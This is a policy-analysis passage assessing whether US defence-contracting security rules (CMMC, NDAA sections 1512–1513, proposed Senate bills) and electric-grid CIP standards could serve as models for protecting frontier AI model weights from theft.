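Contractors in these cases often hadn't implemented the requirements, so the cases don't prove that the requirements are useless. The clearest example is MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor that reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. MORSECORP didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

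The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a case under the False Claims Act. The Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who makes false claims for federal money, and whistleblowers can bring these cases and keep part of the proceeds. Raytheon and another company agreed to pay $8.4 million the same year over similar allegations. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a "consistent drumbeat" of such settlements in 2025.

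The threat of a lawsuit is a useful addition to self-assessment, because an employee who knows the true score has a reason to report it. But the law punishes false statements rather than bad security, so a contractor could honestly report a poor score, promise to improve, and still be an easy target. The False Claims Act applies only where federal money is involved, so it would not cover a developer that exaggerated its security to private customers.

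Stricter rules have not stopped insiders either. Harold Martin had a clearance and worked for several contractors, including at the NSA. Over about two decades he took home government material, much of it classified. Prosecutors estimated that the seized devices held at least 50 terabytes, though not all of that was secret. They didn't show that he gave any of it to a foreign state, but someone who could remove that much data could also have taken a frontier model.

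These cases cannot show how many thefts the rules prevented, but they suggest that a requirement has little effect until someone other than the company checks compliance. The Pentagon suspended most of those checks just before they were due to become routine.

### Whose information it is

The legal basis is the hardest part to transfer. The DFARS clause and CMMC protect information that belongs to the government or that a contractor handles on its behalf. A developer that trains a model with its own money owns the weights, and selling the Pentagon access to the model doesn't make them government information. Both sets of rules also exempt contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products.

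The US government can't easily classify a developer's model weights. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it. The Atomic Energy Act, however, can make nuclear weapons data secret even when a private person creates it. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but a developer couldn't sell a secret model to the public.

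In May, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. A model copy on those networks gets the protection that the government gives its own secrets, but the original remains in the developer's data centre under the developer's own rules.

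The rules would also be hard to apply because frontier developers use their weights every day. Many contractors save money by keeping protected drawings on a small, separate network that few employees use, so that the 110 requirements don't apply to the rest of the company. A frontier developer can't confine its weights in the same way, because it uses them in much of its research and in almost everything it sells. Applying the rules to every system that touches the weights would cover most of the infrastructure it uses to train models and serve customers. The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft are meant to get around this, but they suit a company that uses its best model internally.

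A defence contractor can usually recover part of its security costs through the price of its government contracts. But a frontier developer gets most of its income elsewhere, so it would have to cover these costs itself or charge its ordinary customers more.

### Clearances and foreign staff

SP 800-171 doesn't bar foreign nationals, although export controls often keep them away from weapons data. Security clearances are much more restrictive, because normally only US citizens can hold one. The exceptions for foreigners are narrow and don't extend to top secret material. If a frontier developer had to get clearances for everyone who works closely with its weights, it could lose some of its best researchers at once.

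Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 people need such access and 80 of them are not citizens. The company would have to move those 80 to other work, however trustworthy they were, and the other 120 would have to wait for investigations. In 2024 the average top secret case took around eight months. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a new engineer would wait about twice as long as the lead that the clearance was supposed to protect. Interim clearances can shorten the wait, but the government grants them before it has finished checking.

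A better approach would be to require background investigations without the citizenship rule. The government could investigate only the people with privileged access, perhaps a few dozen, so most research staff would be exempt.

### A customer can only ask for so much

The Pentagon can impose rules on contractors because they want its money. Lockheed Martin gets most of its revenue from the US government, so it can't afford to refuse. Frontier developers can afford to. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, that is at most 4% of one year's sales. Strong protection cost $1.1 billion in the invented example from the earlier comparison of security levels, so a developer facing that bill would be better off giving up the contract.

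Contract rules also lose force when a developer stops working with the Pentagon. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements after a dispute over limits on military use of its Claude models, but that didn't make Anthropic's weights less attractive to foreign spies. Security rules that depend on defence contracts would have little power over a developer in this position, and none over a company that never wanted a contract. Only legislation that covers developers directly, such as the frontier AI bills that Trahan and others have proposed, could reach them all.

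### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress has nevertheless begun by using the Pentagon's purchasing power. The annual defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, has two sections on AI security besides section 6601, which orders the NSA to write guidance.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) mostly covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a policy covering threats such as tampering, data leaks and model extraction (copying a model through its outputs). The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by 31 August on its current practices and their gaps.

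The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) comes much closer to an enforceable standard for developers. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it acquires, then use the DFARS or a similar rule to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, supply chains, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting.

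Unlike EN 304 223, section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. Its strictest requirements are for the highly capable AI systems of greatest interest to attackers. These requirements must offer protection "similar to" that of national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence and controlling weapons.

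The framework's definition of protected material is also unusually broad, including source code, weights, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". Because the definition covers components involved in developing a system, the rules could apply to a developer's own files in its own data centre. They could also apply to a cloud company that hosts the model.

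The main gap is that the definition begins with a system "acquired by the Department of Defense". A developer's newest model, still in internal use, would not count until the Pentagon acquired it. The framework might protect some of the methods behind that model if the developer had also used them in an earlier model that the Pentagon acquired. But it would not protect the new model's weights during the months when they would be most useful to a thief.

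Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The instruction is reasonable, but the result depends on who does the weighing. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast it with a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins", and expect that Congress may have to press the Pentagon to take security seriously.

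The section sets a deadline of 16 June for a progress update to congressional committees, but none for the framework itself. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as something to watch for. The update need not be public, so outsiders may not learn whether the Pentagon sent it. But they should see any change to the DFARS, which would normally go through public rulemaking.

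The section 1513 rules could take years to reach AI developers. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that CMMC also began with a provision in a defence act, the one for 2020, and took years to complete. Nearly six years passed between that act and the first contracts with CMMC requirements. At the same pace, AI developers would first face the section 1513 rules in late 2031.

Congress also told the Pentagon to build the framework by extending its existing systems, including CMMC, as far as feasible. Freshfields took this to mean that the Pentagon was unlikely to abandon CMMC and would extend it to AI. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* notes that the underlying regulation remains in place, so the suspension hasn't disproved that reading. But the AI framework now has a much weaker foundation. If the Pentagon keeps self-assessment for everyone, nobody outside a company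 might check whether it meets the requirements of Congress's strict top tier.

### Two Senate bills

Two further proposals would require developers to tell the Pentagon more about their security. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026. Much of the bill concerns autonomous weapons and surveillance, but one section would add a reporting clause to contracts with companies that supply frontier models.

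A supplier would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights, an attempt by a foreign adversary to obtain its secrets, a compromised supply chain or poisoned data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. The Pentagon would pass the reports to the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command, among others, and notify Congress.

The clause would cover incidents involving any model the contractor develops or hosts, with no general requirement that the Pentagon use it. It would therefore cover the theft of an unreleased model, which makes the bill broader than section 1513 in the most important respect. The clause would also cover failed attempts.

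On 29 September Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company is covered by the bill only if it has or is seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

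Covered contractors would have to report how they vet staff, manage insider threats, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent theft of model weights. They would submit this information with any bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate. According to Vincent, they would also report who has access to the weights. They would notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that posed an acute risk to national security.

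The 90-day certification is probably the most useful part of the bill. It would make a senior person look at the company's security four times a year, and a false statement could lead to a case under the False Claims Act. The bill would also give the government information about weight security that developers don't currently publish.

Neither bill's reporting rules would require a developer to protect its weights to any particular level, and the security guidance in S. 5601 would be voluntary. A contractor could truthfully report that fifty engineers had unsupervised access and keep its contract unless the Pentagon objected. The 72-hour deadlines would start only when the company discovered an incident, and Google took 19 months to notice that Linwei Ding was taking its trade secrets.

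### The defence act for 2027

The next defence act is the obvious place for either bill, because the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has both, also writes the Senate's version of the act. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House version would create a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The programme could reveal weaknesses in models the military uses, but it is much narrower than requiring developers to report attacks on their own networks.

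The House bill also calls for a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Faster approval is compatible with good security if the checks happen early, but it gives officials another reason not to add requirements. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have had the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage within 180 days.

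The Senate tried and failed in July to begin debate on its version. By 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final act, and disagreements over military spending and Iran had made the act's future uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Gillibrand and Banks bills will lapse unless Congress attaches them to the act or passes them separately before January.

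## Whether electric grid security rules would work for AI developers

The security rules for the North American electric grid bind every company that owns or operates a significant part of it, whereas the Pentagon can impose security rules only on companies that want its contracts. The grid rules began as voluntary industry standards, which is roughly where AI security is now, and several authors have proposed them as a model for AI.

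### From voluntary standards to law

In November 1965 a fault in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry responded by setting up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary standards for utilities. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of American security regimes, reports that some utilities didn't follow the standards fully and that NERC asked Congress for enforcement powers.

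In August 2003, overgrown trees and a failed alarm system in Ohio set off an even larger blackout, which left about 50 million people without power. Investigators found that the companies involved had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made such standards enforceable by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

Under Section 215, NERC drafts the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity*. FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on "a specific matter", but it can't write one itself. Compliance became mandatory in June 2007, and FERC approved the first full set of cyber security standards in January 2008.

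Industry specialists draft each standard, NERC publishes it for comment, and the industry votes. A standard normally needs a two-thirds majority, weighted so that no single group, such as transmission owners, can dominate. This process means the drafters know the equipment well, but it also gives utilities a large say in how strict their own rules are.

### What the standards cover

NERC's security rules are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The first, CIP-002, requires companies to sort their systems by how much damage their failure or misuse could do to the grid. The largest control centres are high impact, power plants with at least 1,500 megawatts at one site are generally medium impact, and most of the rest are low impact. Low-impact systems have far fewer requirements.

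The last column of the table adapts some of the standards to model weights, using RAND's security levels as a guide.

| Standard | What it asks of utilities | What a frontier developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004 | Training, criminal record checks, removal of leavers' access | The same, plus checks for foreign pressure and recruitment |
| CIP-005 and CIP-006 | Electronic and physical perimeters | Guarded weight enclaves with a cap on outgoing data |
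| CIP-007 | A check for new security patches at least every 35 days | Much faster patching |
| CIP-009 | Backups and recovery plans | As few copies of the weights as possible |
| CIP-011 | Protection of information about control systems | Protection of weights, code and research secrets |
| CIP-013 | Management of supplier risks | The same for chips, cloud companies and contractors |
| CIP-014 | Protection of critical substations, with an outside review | The same for data centres |
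| CIP-015 | Monitoring of traffic inside the perimeter | Detection of bulk copying and unusual access |

These standards fill some of the largest gaps in EN 304 223, which has nothing on staff vetting or physical security. They also set deadlines, but the one for patching is too slow against attackers with capable AI systems. After finding a relevant patch, a utility has another 35 days to install it or plan some other protection.

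### Audits and penalties

NERC's regional bodies audit the companies that operate the transmission system at least once every three years. They audit other companies according to the risk each poses. Utilities report most violations themselves. The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*.

Actual penalties are much smaller than the maximum. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement over 127 violations of the CIP standards, the largest publicly known penalty for breaking them. NERC rated 13 of the violations as serious risks. Its filing withheld the company's name, but reporters identified the company as Duke Energy, which had revenue of about $24.5 billion in 2018. At today's maximum, 127 violations lasting one day each could cost about $201 million, roughly 20 times the settlement. The largest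 penalty under any of the reliability standards was $25 million in 2009, after a blackout in Florida.

Outsiders now get even less information about violations. In 2019 FERC was considering naming companies that broke the security standards, according to Utility Dive. In 2020 FERC's staff and NERC instead stopped publishing even redacted accounts of violations, because the details could help attackers. There may have been larger penalties since.

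The gap between maximum and actual penalties is likely to appear under AI legislation too. The FRONTIER Act's limit is $1 million per violation per day, but a regulator that wants companies to report their own mistakes will rarely impose it. Mitch and colleagues found that the regimes they studied mostly reserved punishment for serious or repeated failures and otherwise pressed companies to fix the problem.

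The RAND study also outlines compulsory rules for AI. Penalties for the worst violations would start at $10 million and rise by perhaps $5 million a day, with total fines capped at a share of revenue, such as 2%. In the hypothetical example from the case for compulsory rules, a developer saved $600 million by choosing basic over strong security. Under a 2% cap, fines could exceed that saving only if the developer's annual revenue were above $30 billion.

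But an AI regulator could also halt a training run until the developer fixed its security. FERC can't make a similar threat to a large utility, because shutting it down would cause the kind of blackout the rules are meant to prevent.

### What the rules have achieved

Nobody has shown how many attacks the CIP standards have stopped. Mitch and colleagues could not say which of the regimes they studied produced the best security, because too little performance data is public. FERC's audits have generally found that most of the utilities' protections met the requirements, but meeting the requirements doesn't show that a utility would withstand an attack by a state.

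In the standards' early years, each utility decided which of its assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 31% of the companies answering a survey had identified at least one critical asset. NERC later replaced this discretion with fixed criteria such as the 1,500-megawatt threshold. EN 304 223 gives frontier developers similar discretion over their weights.

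Fixed thresholds can miss the risk of a coordinated attack on several smaller sites. In *Preparing for Evolving Cybersecurity Threats Facing the U.S. Electric Grid* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised FERC for approving the threshold without studying such an attack on sites in different places. Five 1,400-megawatt plants would each fall below the threshold, but together they produce 7,000 megawatts. GAO also found that the standards didn't fully cover NIST's general cyber security framework. FERC agreed with the recommendations on both points, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

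Small sites can also give attackers a way to reach large ones. Mabee (2020), a private citizen who campaigns on grid security, objected in a complaint to FERC that the supply chain standard exempted low-impact systems. Since April 2026 utilities have had to control suppliers' remote access to those systems, but the requirements are still limited. An AI standard that applied only to a developer's main training cluster would have the same flaw, since the people who got into Claude Mythos went through a contractor.

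Physical security has probably improved. In April 2013 someone fired a rifle at the Metcalf substation in California and knocked out 17 transformers. The attack led utilities across the country to restructure their security programmes and FERC to order a physical security standard, CIP-014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018). The Service thought the grid was probably more secure than it had been five years earlier, but not necessarily as secure as it needed to be given the industry's own view of the risk. In December 2022 gunfire at two North Carolina substations still cut power to about 45,000 customers.

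Critics often complain that compliance turns into paperwork. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may complete the listed steps and assume they are secure. Rigid rules are easier to enforce, though, and the 2009 survey shows what can happen without them. An AI standard could reduce the problem by combining fixed requirements with tests in which people try to steal the weights, since a company can't pass those by filing documents.

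#### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024, American and allied agencies warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese government. They believed it was keeping access to American infrastructure so it could disrupt services in a crisis. It had been in some networks for at least five years.

The best-documented intrusion at an electric utility was in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the small public utility also supplies neighbouring Boxborough. The hackers got in around February 2023, and the FBI alerted the utility just before Thanksgiving, according to CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network*. By then the utility was installing monitoring software from Dragos, a security company that later published a case study of the intrusion (Dragos, 2025).

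The hackers used a year-old firewall flaw. The utility kept its networks separate, which stopped them from reaching the one that controls its equipment, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a note on a trade publication's account. But they still stole information about the control systems (SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*).

It is unclear whether any CIP standard applied to Littleton. Section 215 excludes local distribution, which is most of what a utility serving two towns does, so Littleton probably faced few or no federal requirements. The case is therefore weak evidence that the CIP standards fail against states, but it shows that a state will spend months inside the network of a utility too small for the strict rules.

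### Keeping the power on or keeping a secret

The hackers took information from Littleton, but there is no sign that they interrupted the electricity supply, which is what a grid's defences most need to protect. A frontier developer whose defences did equally well could keep serving its customers while a foreign intelligence service copied its best model.

The CIP standards mainly protect availability, so they count a device as critical if its loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. Someone who copies model weights may cause no harm for months. An AI version would need a different test, such as how much a copy would help a foreign state and for how long.

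Some grid protections conflict with what an AI developer needs. A utility keeps backups and spare control centres so that it can recover quickly, but each extra copy of a model gives a thief another target. If a grid operator notices something suspicious, cutting off a control system may be more dangerous than leaving it running, but a developer can usually disconnect the enclave that holds its model weights at once and lose only some research time or sales.

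The grid rules protect some secrets. In 2018 a utility that reporters identified as Pacific Gas and Electric agreed to pay $2.7 million after a contractor copied data about its equipment to a poorly protected network. More than 30,000 records were open to the internet for 70 days. The standard behind that penalty would be a useful starting point for AI, but it covers only information that could help someone attack the grid, not information valuable in itself.

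NERC may soon regulate some AI data centres anyway, because of the power they use. In July 2024, a transmission line fault led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once. The law firm Steptoe estimates in *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* that breaking a standard meant to prevent such an event could cost a data centre $17.5 million. Behr (2026) reported in *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* that NERC began moving towards standards for large AI computing sites in March.

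The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to order Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for AI data centres too. A hacker who controlled a data centre's power management could make its demand swing by gigawatts in a fraction of a second (IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026)). Rules on remote access and network separation would also make some thefts of model weights harder. But FERC's authority covers the reliability of the grid, so the rules would protect cooling and power systems but might not cover the servers that hold the weights.

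### Which models would be high impact

The simplest equivalent of 1,500 megawatts is the amount of computing used to train a model. Mitch and colleagues suggest reserving the strictest tier for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas proposes the same figure as a starting point for regulation, but wants the government to update it and eventually test what models can do.

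A fixed computing threshold would soon go out of date. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3 × 10²³ in 68 months. That would put it near the bottom of the RAND study's middle tier. But by then anyone could probably download an equally capable model, so strict protection would have little value.

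A better test of high impact is whether stealing the model would give a foreign state an important capability that it couldn't otherwise get. A model would lose high-impact status once open-weight models, which anyone can download, caught up. The category should also cover unreleased models and any system from which someone could take the weights or the main training methods. A model might stay in the category for only months, whereas a power plant may stay in one for decades, so someone would have to review the list of models continually.

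### Who would write the rules

NERC's voting system suits an industry with many companies of different kinds. If six frontier developers voted under a simple two-thirds rule, any three could block a standard. Cloud companies, chip makers and government customers could vote too, but some own shares in the developers or sell to them.

Utilities also have a reason to police each other that AI developers mostly lack. If one utility neglects its equipment, its neighbours may lose power. If a spy steals from one AI developer, its rivals may lose part of their lead over foreign companies, but they may also gain some of the victim's customers. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) questions whether self-regulation still suits the American electricity industry, now that regulated monopolies no longer dominate it as they once did. That doubt applies even more strongly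 to AI developers, because they compete fiercely.

Christopher Covino nevertheless recommends the NERC model for AI developers in CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, partly because he thinks it is more likely to pass Congress than ordinary regulation. He would build the AI version on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He accepts that companies could capture the new body or write lax standards, and that the grid's system took decades to develop.

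In 2026 the idea became popular under another name, a "FINRA for AI". FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a similar body for AI in July. Most of these proposals focus on testing what models can do, so they would need separate rules to protect models from theft.

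To solve the voting problem, Thomas proposes that technical staff draft the rules and a board with a majority of independent members approve them. A government supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. FERC can also demand a rule by a deadline, but it must rely on NERC to write the text. NERC's board can bypass an industry vote to satisfy a FERC order, and did so in 2024.

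The proposal that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would reportedly make the SEC the supervisor. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to evaluate dangerous models. He would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. The supervisor would also need the NSA's help to judge whether a proposed defence against theft would stop a state.

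#### The critics

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare companies that pay for their own evaluation with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They don't want any AI company money to influence the standards. They also warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become a major target for spies.

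A body that enforced security standards would be an attractive target for attackers even if it had no access to models, because its files would describe every developer's defences and unfixed weaknesses. To limit this risk, its inspectors could examine the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices and leave them there. The body would still need strong security, and a small staff would be easier to vet.

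The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also objects that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. NERC's design may be safer in court than some versions of the FINRA model because FERC must approve every standard and can review any penalty before it takes effect, which is at least 31 days after NERC reports it to FERC. An AI law could copy both safeguards.

### Who would pay

Utilities can usually pass the cost of security on to their customers. Federal law lets transmission companies recover what they prudently spend on meeting the standards, and regulators add it to the prices they approve. If a utility with a million customers spends $12 million a year on compliance, each customer pays about $1 a month. Customers can rarely switch to another local network, so the utility loses little business.

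Frontier developers don't sell at regulated prices. One with annual revenue of $20 billion would have to raise prices by 5% to recover $1 billion of security costs, assuming it kept all its customers. Rivals under the same rules would face similar costs, but foreign companies and providers of open-weight models would not. Thomas suggests a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would also affect many of those competitors, but he intends the charge to fund the regulator, not the developers' security.

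The Institute for Progress suggests offering faster grid connections, instead of money, to data centres that have strong security and can reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. This could be a strong incentive for a developer that would otherwise wait years for power. Congress could offer a similar reward for protecting model weights, although it would not motivate a developer that already had enough power or generated its own.

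### From order to enforcement

The grid's standards take a long time to come into force.

| Standard | FERC orders it | FERC approves it | Utilities must start complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-014, physical security | March 2014 | November 2014 | October 2015 | 1 year 7 months |
| CIP-013, supply chain | July 2016 | October 2018 | October 2020 | 4 years 2 months |
| CIP-015, internal monitoring | January 2023 | June 2025 | October 2028 | 5 years 8 months |

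Open-weight models lag frontier models by about four months, so they could catch up with 17 successive frontier models in the time CIP-015 takes to come into force. A rule that takes this long would have to set a goal instead of listing products.

The physical security standard shows that drafting can be quick. FERC gave NERC 90 days to write it, and NERC finished in 11 weeks because the order was narrow and the industry had just seen a serious attack. Approval and preparation took the remaining 16 months. A handful of rich developers could prepare faster than hundreds of utilities. On RAND's timetable, reaching SL3 would take them six to 12 months, though SL5 would take years under any rule.

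NERC's work on data centres is faster than usual but still slow for AI. It committed to file new standards by the end of 2026, and the Institute for Progress expects no binding duties before 2028. The institute therefore wants FERC to impose temporary security conditions on sites that use the faster connection while NERC writes permanent ones. An AI law could likewise require a few known protections from the start, such as central storage of weights, a register of every copy and two-person approval for access. It could leave the harder defences to the people drafting the standards.
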